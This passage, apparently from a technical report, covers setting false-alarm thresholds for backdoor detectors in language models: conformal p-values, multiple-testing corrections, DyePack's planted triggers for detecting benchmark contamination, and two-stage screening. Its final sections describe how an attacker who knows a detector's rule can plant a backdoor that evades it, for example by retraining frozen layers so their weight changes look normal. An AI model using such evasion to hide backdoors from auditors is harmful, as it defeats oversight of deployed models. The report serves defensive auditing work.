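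With *n* clean models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), however high the suspect scores. The Microsoft test had 13 clean models, so its minimum is 1/14, or 7.1%, which is too high for a test at the 5% level. A 5% test needs at least 19 clean models, a 1% test needs 99, and a 0.1% test needs 999. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a fixed threshold and said conformal prediction was outside the scope of their work. The validation set for the meta classifier of Yan and colleagues would also have been too small for a 5% test, since it had 20 models and presumably only about half were clean.

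Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among *n* clean models held out for the purpose, which amounts to a conformal test at the level 1/(*n* + 1). The level is therefore 14% with six clean models and 1% with 99. Adding a clean model never lowers the threshold, so it never increases the detection rate. Khilar makes a similar criticism of a discarded rule for selecting layers, which became weaker as the defender collected more clean models.

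It is better to choose the significance level first and then find the matching rank. For a 5% test with 99 clean models, the auditor flags a suspect model if at most four of the clean models score as high or higher.

The guarantee is an average over all the clean sets an auditor might have collected, so the true false positive rate for a particular set can be higher than the chosen level. If α is that level and ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For a 1% test with 99 clean models, the true rate has a 14% chance of being above 2% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. This is why the confidence bound in an earlier section required 299 clean models for a rate of 1%, while the conformal test needs only 99. Even with 1,600 clean models, Bates and colleagues consider it quite possible for a 1% test to have a true rate above 1.5%.

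Users who want more than a guarantee that holds on average can use larger p-values, which are valid for a chosen share of sets of clean models. With 1,000 clean models in each set and a share of 90%, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

A threshold set using reference models won't help if those models differ from the clean models that the auditor will examine. In *CBD* (2023), a study of a detector for classifiers, the defender trains the reference models on a small set of clean data. The detector adds random noise to one example of each class and measures the largest share of predictions that go to a single class. Some of the reference models may score unusually high, so the defender can treat *m* of the *N* models as outliers.

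This allowance for outliers raises the false positive rate if the high-scoring reference models are in fact ordinary clean ones. With 19 reference models and two assumed outliers, the printed formula gives a p-value of zero to any suspect that outscores at least 17 of them. A clean suspect of the same kind as the reference models would do so 15% of the time, even if the test's nominal false positive rate is 5%.

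*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects more bluntly that an auditor who has a clean model for the task could simply use that model instead. This is a good argument against detectors that need a clean model as capable as the suspect. But reference models often don't have to be good enough to deploy. Khilar's, for example, could be trained on an unrelated task, though it is less clear that such models would give the right alarm threshold.

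### Scanning thousands of models

In a scan of 10,000 clean models, a 1% test raises about 100 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of models. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator could flag only models with p-values of 0.000005 or less. With conformal p-values, this requires at least 199,999 clean reference models.

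The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the more modest goal of limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator chooses *q*, the expected share to tolerate, and sorts the p-values of all *m* models from smallest to largest. They then find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flag the first *k* models.

Suppose five models have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, and *q* is 10%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the largest one below its limit, so the operator flags the first three models.

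The procedure doesn't require an estimate of the base rate, but it still needs many clean reference models when backdoors are rare. To flag exactly 10 of 10,000 models with *q* at 10%, the operator needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, which require at least 9,999 reference models. An operator who is willing to investigate 20 models and expects half of the alarms to be false needs 999 reference models.

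Conformal p-values from one scan aren't independent, because they all use the same reference models. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two reference sets that convert the same scores into different p-values. If the reference models happen to score unusually low, every model in the scan looks more suspicious than it should.

Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the share of alarms that are false within *q* despite this dependence, again on average over reference sets. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. For large collections with three times as many suspects as reference models, a nominal 5% Fisher test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time, and more than 70% of the time for the unluckiest tenth of reference sets. An operator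 who wants to know whether a repository contains any backdoored models should therefore not use Fisher's method without a correction.

### When the tester controls the randomness

In one related problem, the tester can calculate the false positive rate exactly, without any clean models. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) uses backdoors to find out whether a developer trained a model on a public benchmark's test questions, which would inflate the model's results.

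Before publishing the benchmark, its creators add questions that each contain one of *B* trigger phrases. For each phrase, they draw one of *K* possible answers at random and mark it as correct. A model trained on the published file tends to learn these pairings. To check a model, the creators find its most frequent answer to the questions with each phrase and count how many match the answers drawn.

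A model that has never encountered the file has a chance of 1/*K* of matching each phrase, even if it always answers "A" when uncertain. The number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least τ matches is

Σ (from *i* = τ to *B*) of [*B*! / (*i*!(*B* − *i*)!)] × (1/*K*)^*i* × (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*).

With eight phrases and ten possible answers, a clean model has a 57% chance of at least one match, but only a 0.000073% chance of seven or more. Cheng and colleagues tested five open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. With eight phrases, every model they had trained on the test questions matched at least seven, and no clean model matched more than one.

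In one case, a version of Llama 2 trained on open-ended answers matched only four of eight phrases. The paper gives the false positive rate at a threshold of four matches as 5.02%, but the formula gives 0.50%, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

The calculation is exact because the tester makes the random choices and knows their probabilities. But the creators draw the answers only once per benchmark. Clean models with the same answering habits will match the same phrases, so the test could falsely flag a whole family of models together.

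An auditor looking for somebody else's backdoor can't use this method, because the attacker has already chosen the trigger and the behaviour. It doesn't work for older benchmarks either, since their creators would have had to add the phrases before publication.

### Screening in two stages

A second detector can remove many false alarms if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an operator scans 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, using a detector with PICCOLO's detection and false positive rates, then runs a second detector on only the flagged models. The second detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%.

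| Stage | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 8.1 | 400 | 2% |
| Second detector, independent errors | 6.5 | 8 | 45% |
| Second detector, half the false alarms shared | 6.5 | 200 | 3% |

If the detectors make independent errors, the second one reduces 400 false alarms to 8. But if half of the 400 clean models have a weakness that sets off both detectors, such as a strong natural trigger, about 200 false alarms remain. This is consistent with the second detector's 2% false positive rate, because 2% of the 9,990 clean models is about 200, and all of them could be among the 400 that the first detector flagged.

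The operator therefore needs to know the second detector's false positive rate on clean models that the first one has flagged. Few tests are large enough to measure it. If the first detector's false positive rate is 4%, developers have to scan about 1,250 clean models to get 50 flagged ones. PICCOLO's test on TrojAI models produced only about three flagged clean models.

TrojAI included clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged, which is some evidence that detectors share false alarms. Two trigger-inversion methods seem especially likely to react to the same natural trigger. Combining one of them with weight analysis is probably safer, but an unusual training set could still affect both.

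In this example, the second detector also misses 1.6 of the 8.1 backdoored models that the first one caught. If the two detectors' errors are independent, a model that the first flags and the second passes still has a combined likelihood ratio of about 4. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the operator should investigate it anyway if a miss is more than about 240 times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, the operator can use the second result to decide which models to examine first, but not to drop a model that passes.

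The first threshold can be much lower than without a second stage, because most of its false alarms lead only to another scan. If that scan uses a hundredth of the resources of a full investigation, the likelihood ratio needed to justify it is about a hundredth as large.

### If the costs and the base rate are guesses

Auditors will often have little evidence for the numbers they put into the cost rule, but they can check whether other plausible numbers would change the decision. The table gives the likelihood ratio required for a range of base rates and costs, and what each ratio implies for a user of PICCOLO.

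| Base rate | A miss costs 10 false alarms | 100 false alarms | 1,000 false alarms | 10,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10: investigate alarms | 1: investigate alarms | 0.1: investigate every model | 0.01: investigate every model |
| 0.1% | 100: investigate none | 10: investigate alarms | 1: investigate alarms | 0.1: investigate every model |
| 0.01% | 1,000: investigate none | 100: investigate none | 10: investigate alarms | 1: investigate alarms |

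For a given base rate, investigating only the alarms is the best policy over a roughly hundredfold range of cost ratios. This range's width equals the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by that of a pass. For BAIT on the code-writing models, the range is only 1.4-fold, so its verdicts would hardly ever change what an auditor should do.

The detector's rates are uncertain too. At a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 100, a PICCOLO alarm has about twice the required likelihood ratio. But its test results are compatible with a range of false positive rates, which give likelihood ratios from about 8 to 68. At the low end, the alarm wouldn't justify an investigation. Settling this would require testing more clean models, because better cost estimates wouldn't narrow the range.

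### If the scores are poorly calibrated

Detector scores often look like probabilities but don't measure the probability that a model has a backdoor. BAIT's Q-score and the similarity score from Microsoft's scanner both run from 0 to 1, yet neither can be used directly in a rule that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed backdoors.

Conformal p-values avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. For the cost rule, developers can estimate a likelihood ratio by comparing how often backdoored and clean models score in the same range. Few published collections have enough models of both kinds in each range to do this.

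Developers could help auditors choose a threshold that suits the consequences of each kind of error and the size of the scan by reporting the detection rate at several fixed false positive rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and the number of clean models behind each figure. In the invented collection, the detection rate is 40% with no false positives, 80% at a false positive rate of 10%, and 100% at 50%. Because the collection has only ten clean models, it gives no detection rate for false positive rates between zero and 10%.

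Such a list would also show whether a different threshold could help. All five backdoored models that Microsoft's scanner missed had scores close to zero. A slightly lower threshold would have added a false alarm without catching any of them.

### If attackers know the threshold

An attacker who knows the detector's rule can train a model to pass it. Khilar demonstrated this on an early version of the trigger-naming method, which ignored parts of the model whose weights had changed much less than is typical in clean models. For GPT-2-medium, the cutoff was 0.68 times the typical change.

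Acting as an attacker, Khilar kept the first six layers fixed while planting the backdoor, then trained those layers on clean data so that their weights changed by a normal amount. After eight passes through the clean data, the backdoors still worked, but the method identified the trigger in only one of four models. A simpler rule that always read the same layers identified the trigger in all four.

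Attackers can lower the detection rate in this way, but they can't change how clean models score, so a false positive rate measured on suitable clean models remains valid. At a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 100, a PICCOLO alarm justifies an investigation if the detection rate is above about 40%. Yan and colleagues found much lower rates on some of their own models, so it isn't safe to assume the rate is that high. A lower detection rate also makes a pass less reassuring. At 40%, a pass would reduce the odds of a backdoor by only a little more than a third, compared with four fifths at PICCOLO's measured detection rate.

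Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can make the score as low as possible. Randomly varying the test prompts or the layers after receiving the model is probably more useful. Developers should also test the detector against attackers who know how it works, and report those results at the same fixed false positive rates as the other detection rates.

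A detector can sometimes recover part of what such an attacker has hidden. In each of the eight models that Khilar trained with a penalty against the method, a trigger token no longer ranked first overall but still ranked first in at least one of the places examined. Reporting the top token from each of ten places would have revealed the trigger in all eight. But a clean model also has a top token in each place, and Khilar hasn't measured how often the longer list would cause a false alarm. If an auditor flagged a model whenever any of the ten tokens scored above its own threshold, each set for a 1% false positive rate, the overall rate could be as high as 10%. The auditor would have to use clean models to set a new threshold for the whole list.
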